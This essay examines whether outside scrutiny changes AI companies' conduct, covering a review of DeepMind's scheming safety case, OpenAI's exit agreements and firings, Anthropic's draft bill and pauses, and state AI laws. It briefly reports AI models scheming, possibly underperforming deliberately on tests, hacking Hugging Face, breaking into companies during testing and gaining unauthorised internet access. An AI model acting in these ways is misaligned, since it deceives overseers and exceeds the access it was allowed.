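A review of a Google DeepMind document shows how much experts can do with little access, and where they get stuck. DeepMind had published a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The argument had two steps:

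1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human.
2. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

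They found substantial gaps in DeepMind's safety case. DeepMind never defined "severe harm" or specified whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant skills on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack them in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

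The reviewers challenged the first step of the argument by citing two disasters that didn't require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion. Neither case involved an AI with hidden goals, but both show that one mistake can do enormous damage if it reaches an important system and the ordinary checks fail.

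Limited access hampered the reviewers at several points. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they had to work out for themselves how the model might be used and what could go wrong. With closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. The review shows that outsiders can find flaws in a company's reasoning, but not that the company will fix them.

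Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing its safety case and worried that criticism might discourage others from doing the same. They therefore kept their criticism constructive and specific, which also makes it more useful to the engineers who have to respond.

### Access, expertise and the volume of criticism

A company can't fix a fault in response to criticism until somebody finds it. The chance that outside scrutiny leads to a repair is therefore the chance of finding the fault multiplied by the chance that the company then acts. To use invented numbers, if expert testers with good access have a 60% chance of finding a dangerous fault, and the company repairs 90% of what they report, the chance of a repair is 54%. A much larger number of critics who see only public documents might have a 5% chance of finding it, and the chance of a repair would then be only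 5% even if their anger forced the company to repair everything they found.

Public criticism matters much more when a company ignores private reports. If the company repaired only 10% of the faults that the expert testers reported, the chance that a fault is found and repaired would fall to 6%. Publicity that raised the repair rate to 50% would increase that chance to 30%. Gender Shades may have been partly such a case, because outsiders could easily find the fault and the companies needed a reason to fix it quickly.

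For frontier labs, finding the fault is often the harder part. A skilled tester may need weeks with an unreleased model or an internal monitoring system, and many of the people who could do the work are employed by the labs. Public worry can't supply the skill, but it might help outside testers get access, since a company that wants the public's trust has a reason to let credible outsiders in. The public would do more good by demanding that testers have real access and the freedom to publish than by demanding another set of principles.

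## Cases in which pressure did or did not change a company's conduct

A case history starts from one decision and works back through who was complaining, what the company knew and how it explained itself. Because other explanations are always possible, a change should pass four tests before outside pressure gets the credit:

1. The change followed the pressure closely.
2. The company or its insiders named the pressure as a reason.
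3. Rival causes, such as a new law, a lawsuit, an internal finding or profit, explain the change less well.
4. The change lasted.

No single test can show whether public pressure changed a company's conduct. A lab that announces an average of one safety change a month, at random times, will announce one within a week after any given scandal about a fifth of the time, so a change has to address the complaint as well as follow it. The company's own explanation isn't enough either, because it may credit critics to look responsive or deny their influence to look principled. Ruling out other causes is usually the most important check and the hardest, because outsiders rarely see the test result or sales forecast behind a decision. Checking whether a change lasted helps identify symbolic compliance, which tends to fade as news coverage does.

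The tests work less well for failures. Critics who don't get what they want may still have delayed a decision or softened it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Willison (2024) quoted the central passage, according to which the ban was for life and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

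Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he hadn't known about it and was "genuinely embarrassed", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Vox then obtained documents he and other senior executives had signed, which cast doubt on his claim that he hadn't known. On May 23, about a week after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

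This is the clearest success among the well-known cases. No new law or court ruling required the change, which came quickly and addressed the exact complaint. Altman also apologised for what Vox had exposed.

Altman also said that OpenAI had already spent about a month correcting its exit paperwork. If so, Vox's story may only have sped up the change. But the correction he described was to the standard documents, and the general release of people who had already signed came after the story. OpenAI was under pressure from its own researchers too. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led its work on controlling very advanced AI, left the same week, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered him publicly over the weekend.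 The reporting and the departures probably reinforced each other, since a company losing prominent staff has more reason to avoid looking as if it is gagging them.

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had released a majority of former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, so some may have remained bound, and they would have been the least able to complain about it. But former staff have criticised OpenAI freely since then, including William Saunders, who testified before the Senate that September.

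OpenAI said it had never used the power it gave up, so the concession was small. It didn't directly make any model safer, but it helps by letting employees who have seen a skipped test or an ignored warning talk about it after they leave.

### Character.AI and its younger users

Character.AI runs a service on which people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Other families sued later. The company added protections for teenagers in stages, including a separate model for them in December 2024. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters the following month.

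The company said it acted partly because of outside pressure, citing news reports and questions from regulators. But it also had legal reasons to act. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, California had just passed a law on them, and the day before the announcement, US senators had proposed banning them for minors.

Lawsuits and official inquiries are forms of scrutiny, so they fit the claim that outsiders changed the company's conduct. But they are also an alternative to public worry as the explanation. A company facing lawsuits over children's deaths has reason to exclude children even if the public has never heard of the cases, because each further month of conversations could lead to another lawsuit. The timing also supports the legal explanation. A year of terrible publicity led to filters and a separate model, but the ban came only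 once regulators and legislators were moving to act.

The two causes are hard to separate completely, because legislators took up the issue partly in response to grieving parents who had told their stories in public. The ban took effect, but how much it protects teenagers depends on how well the company can tell them from adults.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a draft federal law on AI safety, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill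 after a safety backlash*.

Even then, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal court in Washington, D.C. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported this requirement and said the draft would bar every other agency from halting a model's development, release or internal use. Wiblin adds that the judge would owe the department no deference and that an order would expire after 45 days, when the department would have to prove its case again. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

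Safety advocates were angry about Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House, and said it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but he called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, instead objected that the draft covered too many companies and would hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

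Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded on October 18. In his statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he made one firm promise, to rewrite the section on state law. On the other complaints, he offered discussion or future proposals. Six weeks later, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out principles for legislation that went noticeably further.

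| Complaint about the draft | Cimino, October 18 | Amodei, November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| It overrides too much state law | Anthropic will revise the wording | A federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas |
| It makes a dangerous model too hard to block | Anthropic will continue the "dialogue" | Government should be able to block releases and internal use through a defined administrative process |
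| The damage and casualty thresholds are too high | It is probably time to re-evaluate them | Government should act on "an unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Labs could choose lenient evaluators | Proposals will follow | Government agencies, or organisations they license, should test models |

The October promise does well on the first two tests. It came two days after the leak, and Cimino organised his statement around the critics' complaints. He had little other reason to reopen a text his company had been circulating as its own request.

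Wiblin reported that Anthropic seemed willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt a model themselves. That limit matters more than the concessions, because if California's government believed a lab was about to do something catastrophic, it would have to hope that the Commerce Secretary agreed and could win in court. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court.

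Anthropic may have had a reason other than commercial interest for its position. According to The Straits Times, the Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic might therefore sincerely want a judge between itself and the executive branch. As Wiblin points out, though, that experience is a reason to keep power out of Washington, whereas the draft took power away from the states.

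Politics may explain the November principles better than the backlash does. By then Democrats had won the House. On November 19 Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, had called for a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Amodei took nearly the same position 11 days later. He may have been responding to his critics or anticipating what Congress would do.

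The change is also mainly a promise and an essay. The phrase "in most areas" leaves open whether a state could halt a model, the point Anthropic had been least willing to give up. Amodei seemed to see the October episode partly as a problem of presentation. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he replied to Calvin on October 21, conceding that Anthropic could have handled some of the criticism better, and then listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. The revision will count as a success for the critics if Anthropic lobbies for text that follows the November principles even when a weaker bill is more likely to pass.

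### Anthropic's pledge to stop

The draft bill was a request to legislators. Eight months earlier Anthropic had changed a promise about its own conduct.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The version adopted in February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. It no longer requires the company to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fall behind, but it adds reporting duties, including a public safety roadmap and regular risk assessments of its models, some with outside review.

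Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had not adopted the kind of rules the policy was meant to inspire. One company could not manage some safeguards alone, such as protecting model weights from the most capable governments. And if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

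The last reason is serious, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and this one lapsed as competition intensified.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it had warned that without the law, labs might face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programs to compete. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that the law would keep transparency commitments from being "abandoned quietly". It created a separate framework to comply with the law and kept its scaling policy voluntary. Two months later, when Anthropic weakened the scaling policy's promise to stop, California could still enforce the compliance framework, but only the company's reputation protected the promise.

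Anthropic kept the pledge for almost two and a half years, and might have dropped it sooner or offered fewer reports in exchange without the prospect of criticism. The Pentagon's ban came in the same month as the policy change, but that dispute was over military uses of Claude. Competition explains the change much better, and it outweighed whatever pressure the company felt to keep its pledge.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

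At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped investigate the July breach in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the evaluation group OpenAI brought in to examine the breach.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was really fired for spending months warning colleagues that they were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang thought the remaining staff would conclude that anyone who raised concerns could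 be fired next, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI gave a different account on October 9. It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed that the industry should ensure its models can still be monitored.

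Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI dismissed the researchers in simultaneous meetings, but they say the reasons it gave were vague and differed from person to person. That made Wiblin suspect a pretext, though he also noted a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation. OpenAI may have found a real leak that it can't describe without revealing more. The researchers may also have been careful. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, they wrote in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

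The effect on other employees depends more on why they think Korbak lost his job than on the actual reason. An engineer who thinks it was for answering METR's questions will answer fewer of them. If OpenAI's version is accurate, the company could limit that damage by having an independent body, such as the board's safety committee, review the evidence and publish a conclusion.

The public outcry didn't get the researchers their jobs back, but it did lead OpenAI to repeat its promise about outside assessors one day after their letter demanded it. That would be a modest success if the assessors got real access, and the early signs are mixed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that the labs are letting evaluators in but giving them less than the employee-like access they had promised, to protect the labs' own secrets.

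### The boycott over OpenAI's defence contract

Customers who objected to OpenAI's contract with the Department of Defense in early 2026 had even less information than METR. They knew the contract existed, and they could respond by no longer using OpenAI's products.

Sensor Tower's 295% jump in uninstalls, the best measurement of how many users left, is also hard to interpret. It means that people deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the usual rate for one day. If one user in 2,000 normally deletes it on a given day, about one in 500 did so that Saturday. A company with more than 900 million weekly users would lose little from one such day, but at that rate it would lose roughly half its users in a year. The later fall in ChatGPT's market share is a larger loss, but Gemini's growth accounts for at least some of it.

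Within days, Altman admitted that the deal looked bad, and OpenAI added language to its Pentagon contract barring the deliberate use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The timing is consistent with a response to public pressure, and Altman's remark comes close to acknowledging that pressure. But staff were objecting at the same time, and OpenAI had more to fear from losing researchers than from losing subscribers. Outsiders also can't check whether the Pentagon complies with the new language. OpenAI kept the contract, so the boycott failed in its main aim.

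Public disapproval may have influenced OpenAI more on matters the boycotters hadn't asked about. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* reported that in late March OpenAI shelved plans for erotic content in ChatGPT, closed its video app Sora and promised $1 billion in charitable grants within the year. It interpreted these moves as attempts to win back the public and investors before a stock-market listing, but none of them made the models safer for the uses that had started the dispute.

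According to the same article, Anthropic had gained a reputation as the anti-war AI company while systems containing its technology were being used in a war. Customers who switched to Claude in protest were rewarding Anthropic for a real dispute with the Pentagon, but the two companies differed less than it seemed from outside.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI made much costlier changes later in the year, but the evidence suggests that public pressure did not cause them. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On September 28 it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's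 *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

All of this happened during a public uproar about AI, so it passes the timing test, but it fails the next two. OpenAI explained its actions by citing what its models had done and what its researchers had found. A model getting onto the internet when it shouldn't is reason enough to stop training it, so a company with no critics might have done the same.

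Outsiders may still have contributed to the second pause. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion in its own systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. METR then published a detailed report in late August, before the second pause. With another company and an independent investigator involved, OpenAI could not have handled the breach privately. It is reasonable to suspect that this made managers quicker to stop the next time, but nobody at OpenAI has said so publicly.

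The September pause lasted 11 days. Since then, OpenAI has continued at least one precaution, keeping its frontier training runs off the live internet.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He adds that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision and that Anthropic acted "proactively". The company was moving technical employees to safety and security work and building computing systems that would be harder to steal from, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models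 to improve safety*. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

If Amodei's account is complete, outside pressure did not directly cause the delay. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* described months of growing demands for a slowdown, and a recent METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. These conditions could have influenced the decision even if no single event forced it.

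Amodei's essay also describes how reputation can influence companies without anyone complaining. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice, "almost without fail". This is rare first-hand testimony that labs respond to what job candidates want, although it comes from the person with the most to gain from the theory. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. If Amodei is right about the mechanism, a voluntary delay partly serves to build a company's reputation, which it can do because the public is concerned about safety.

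The essay's timing raises a different suspicion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on October 26. By the end of November, it had listed its shares and the same delay was being presented as evidence of leadership. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule or will see training begin. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company was simply between training runs, though one replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay that Anthropic really changed its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring lawsuits. It also shows that the company decided on the delay before the November elections.

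Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them for unrelated reasons. Anthropic had also released new versions of Claude earlier in November, so it still had something new to sell despite the delay.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company loses only a little of the progress it would have made.

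Another of Amodei's measures may matter more. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this rule throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for such research. Lifland expects this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. But Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment, and Anthropic itself decides which projects are exempt as safety work.

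Counting days also leaves out part of the benefit, because the six weeks could make the new model's weights much harder to steal even if the model arrives at almost the same time. An outside security team could check that improvement, which would be more informative than counting days.

The pledge that Anthropic gave up in February would have required the company to stop when its safeguards fell behind. With this delay in November, it did roughly that without any policy requiring it. Supporters can say that the company's character mattered more than the document, but the pause depended on its leaders' judgment, and outsiders have nothing to hold the company to if those leaders judge differently next time.

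### Cases that leave no story

These episodes all became well known because something dramatic happened, such as a leak, a death, a dismissal or a stock-market record. They are a poor sample of how companies respond to pressure, because journalists have little to write about when a tester privately reports a fault and the company fixes it.

Pressure could look weaker than it is if companies comply privately. For example, a lab might receive 200 complaints from critics, settle 150 privately and reject 50. If reporters cover ten of the rejected complaints and the lab then gives way on five, the public record shows a success rate of 50%, although the lab has acted on 155 of the 200 complaints, or 78%. Deterrence is even harder to detect, because another company may have read about OpenAI's exit agreement and quietly removed a harsh clause from its own.

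Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, according to KTVU. Scrutiny led to disclosure in this case, but late. If no reporter had asked, the incident would be missing from lists of cases like this one, as are any that reporters still haven't found.

The sample is also narrow. Seven of the eight cases concern OpenAI or Anthropic, and six took place in 2026, four of them between August and November. Anthropic gets more than its share of attention partly because it has made more promises, and a lab that never pledged to pause can't be accused of breaking that pledge. These cases don't show how xAI or a Chinese developer would react to the same pressure.

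Within those limits, the companies gave way most readily when they had little to lose. OpenAI gave up a power it said it had never used, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite a draft. Critics couldn't get OpenAI to abandon a defence contract or Anthropic to keep a pledge that might have made it lose the lead. Character.AI gave up a whole group of customers, but it was facing lawsuits at the time. The expensive pauses of 2026 followed internal findings or, by Amodei's account, the company's own standards.

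In the table below, a "yes" supports giving credit to outside pressure.

| Case | Followed pressure closely? | Named as a reason? | Rival causes weaker? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops its ban on criticism, 2024 | Yes, about a week | Yes, in effect | Mostly; paperwork already under review | Apparently |
| Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chat, 2025 | Partly; a year after the first lawsuit | Yes | No; lawsuits, regulators and new laws | It took effect |
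| Anthropic promises to revise its draft bill, 2026 | Yes, two days | Yes | In October yes; by November the elections mattered too | Too early; a promise and a set of principles |
| Anthropic weakens its pledge to stop, 2026 | No; it moved against the pressure | No; it cited rivals, unclear tests and absent rules | No; competition was stronger | The pledge lasted under two and a half years |
| OpenAI fires three safety researchers, 2026 | Only a repeated promise on outside assessors, one day later | Yes, for that promise | Unclear; it was already negotiating contracts | Dismissals stand; access still incomplete |
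| OpenAI revises its defence contract, 2026 | Yes, within days | Partly | Unclear; staff objected too | Contract stands; outsiders can't check the new terms |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Yes, but so did the internal findings | No | No; its own models' behaviour explains it | Pauses ended; limits on internet access remain |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, 2026 | Loosely; after months of demands | No; "proactively" | Unclear; reputation and security both fit | Due to run until at least January |

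## What public concern has done to AI policy

Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats only when regulators and legislators were preparing to act, which suggests that the prospect of a law can change a company's behavior after bad press alone has failed. But critics of alarm about AI say that worried governments pass bad laws, which can do more harm than they prevent. Governments have passed enough AI rules since 2023 to test that claim.

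### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models and, as Paganini reported in *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands* (2023), no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI restored access on April 28. The Garante was concerned about privacy and children, so the episode can't show how fear of extinction affects policy. But programmers in other European countries kept access to the chatbot, so comparing them with programmers in Italy gives some idea of the harm a sudden, strict AI rule can do.

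The first estimate of the harm from Italy's ban on ChatGPT was high. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release a new version of their software, relative to programmers in Austria and France, but they then recovered. Even before the ban, only about 2.4% of these programmers released anything on a given day, and broader measures of their work showed no clear fall.

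A year later Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison group. They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban with the same days of the week after, and subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

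Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the amount or quality of code Italians produced, but they closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). The share of users who closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.4%. Programmers with newer accounts did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and projects accepted more of their changes, though the gain soon shrank. ChatGPT may have been giving novices wrong answers that they struggled to spot, or it may have distracted them.

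Kreitmeir and Raschky still advise governments to consider the economic cost of such bans. That is sensible, but their later figures hardly show a cost, and anyone who cites the 50% drop as evidence that overregulation does harm is citing a version of the study that the 2024 paper supersedes. The study could have missed a cost, though, because it covers only four working days and only public code. Italians could also get round the ban with a virtual private network, and GitHub's own coding assistant still worked. Losing today's far more capable models for a month would probably do much more harm.

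The gain is easier to see. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out on April 12 what OpenAI had to do by April 30 to get the ban lifted. OpenAI then made several changes, which Paganini lists:

- It published a notice explaining which personal data it used for training.
- It gave everyone in Europe, including people who had never used ChatGPT, an online form for keeping their data out of training.
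- It offered to delete false information about people, though it said it couldn't yet correct it.
- It asked new users for their date of birth and blocked those under 13.

OpenAI told the regulator that it had made these changes to comply with the order, so the order almost certainly caused them. Some also helped people far outside Italy. The age check was the weakest change because a 12-year-old can enter a false birth year.

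In 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for lacking adequate age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, according to Reuters' *Un tribunal italien annule l'amende de 15 millions d'euros*. A Rome court annulled it in March 2026 because Ireland's regulator had by then become the competent authority, according to Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* (2026). The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

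The Garante's demands look proportionate. Forcing the service offline is harder to defend, because the regulator could have set the same deadline without doing so. OpenAI might have moved more slowly without the threat of losing the Italian market, but the Garante never tried the milder option.

### The state laws on frontier AI

In the United States, the states have passed most of the AI legislation. California passed a law on frontier AI in September 2025, and New York followed in December and Illinois on July 6, 2026. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models have crossed, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The laws require developers to publish a safety framework, describe new models, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

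Illinois was the first to add a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must report a serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

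These laws mostly address the harms that specialists stress. The Illinois law targets large-scale disasters, such as an AI model helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Voters share the fear of hacking, but they also worry a great deal about jobs, children and electricity bills, which the main duties in these laws don't address.

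Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt more directly with everyday worries. It covered AI used in decisions about employment, housing, credit, insurance and education, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). In May 2026, while Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over the law, Colorado replaced it with one based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

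Legislators don't seem to have chased the public's most vivid fears, as they should have if availability cascades were driving these laws. All three laws predate the alarm of September 2026, and the Illinois bill was modelled on California's, which had passed ten months earlier. Legislators did use vivid stories, though. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a water utility.

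The laws also have supporters who are unlikely to be acting out of panic. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill, although TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgments. Laws that suit AEI and the two best-known labs are unlikely to be an overreaction, though they may be too mild.

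The prospect of these laws has already changed what OpenAI publishes. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, OpenAI released a new governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states. Auditors will have to determine whether its engineers now do anything differently, and they don't start until January 2028.

### How officials see AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys, one in 2022 and one in 2023, each of about 500 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

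| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs. Critics of alarm worry about this situation, in which support for rules grows quickly among people who admit they don't understand the subject.

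Yet the officials did not support every proposal. While 80% thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial and 72% favoured rules to make AI safe, robust and fair, only 52% wanted hiring systems audited for bias, and 58% rejected a universal basic income. Their worries were fairly ordinary, with most expecting more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation.

The survey can't show whether the officials were reacting to ChatGPT, to the news coverage or to their voters. Most of the officials expected to make no decisions about AI in the next few years. Hatz and colleagues argue that local officials influence state laws, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington state, but the people who wrote the frontier laws may have known more and thought differently.

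### The industry's money

Part of the industry responded to public concern by trying to influence who gets elected. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal rules to replace state ones, launched in August 2025. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Meta set up a separate committee, partly to oppose state regulation.

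The other side had industry money too. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that the main committee of Public First, which supports stricter rules, had raised. The table shows how the two networks fared in the November 2026 midterms, using figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
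| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Won | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. A donor who supports likely winners is mostly buying access to them, and even that may not work. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then endorsed state AI rules.

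The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law, was far behind when the Leading the Future network attacked him in November 2025, and the attention helped him at first (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Bores lost in June, after the network had spent $8 million against him and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him.

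The industry's money is hard to credit with that result because the losing side spent almost twice as much. The network also lost support in winning. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI employees, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. The protests are some of the better evidence that a lab's staff can restrain its leaders, although the restraint applied to a campaign donation rather than a model release.

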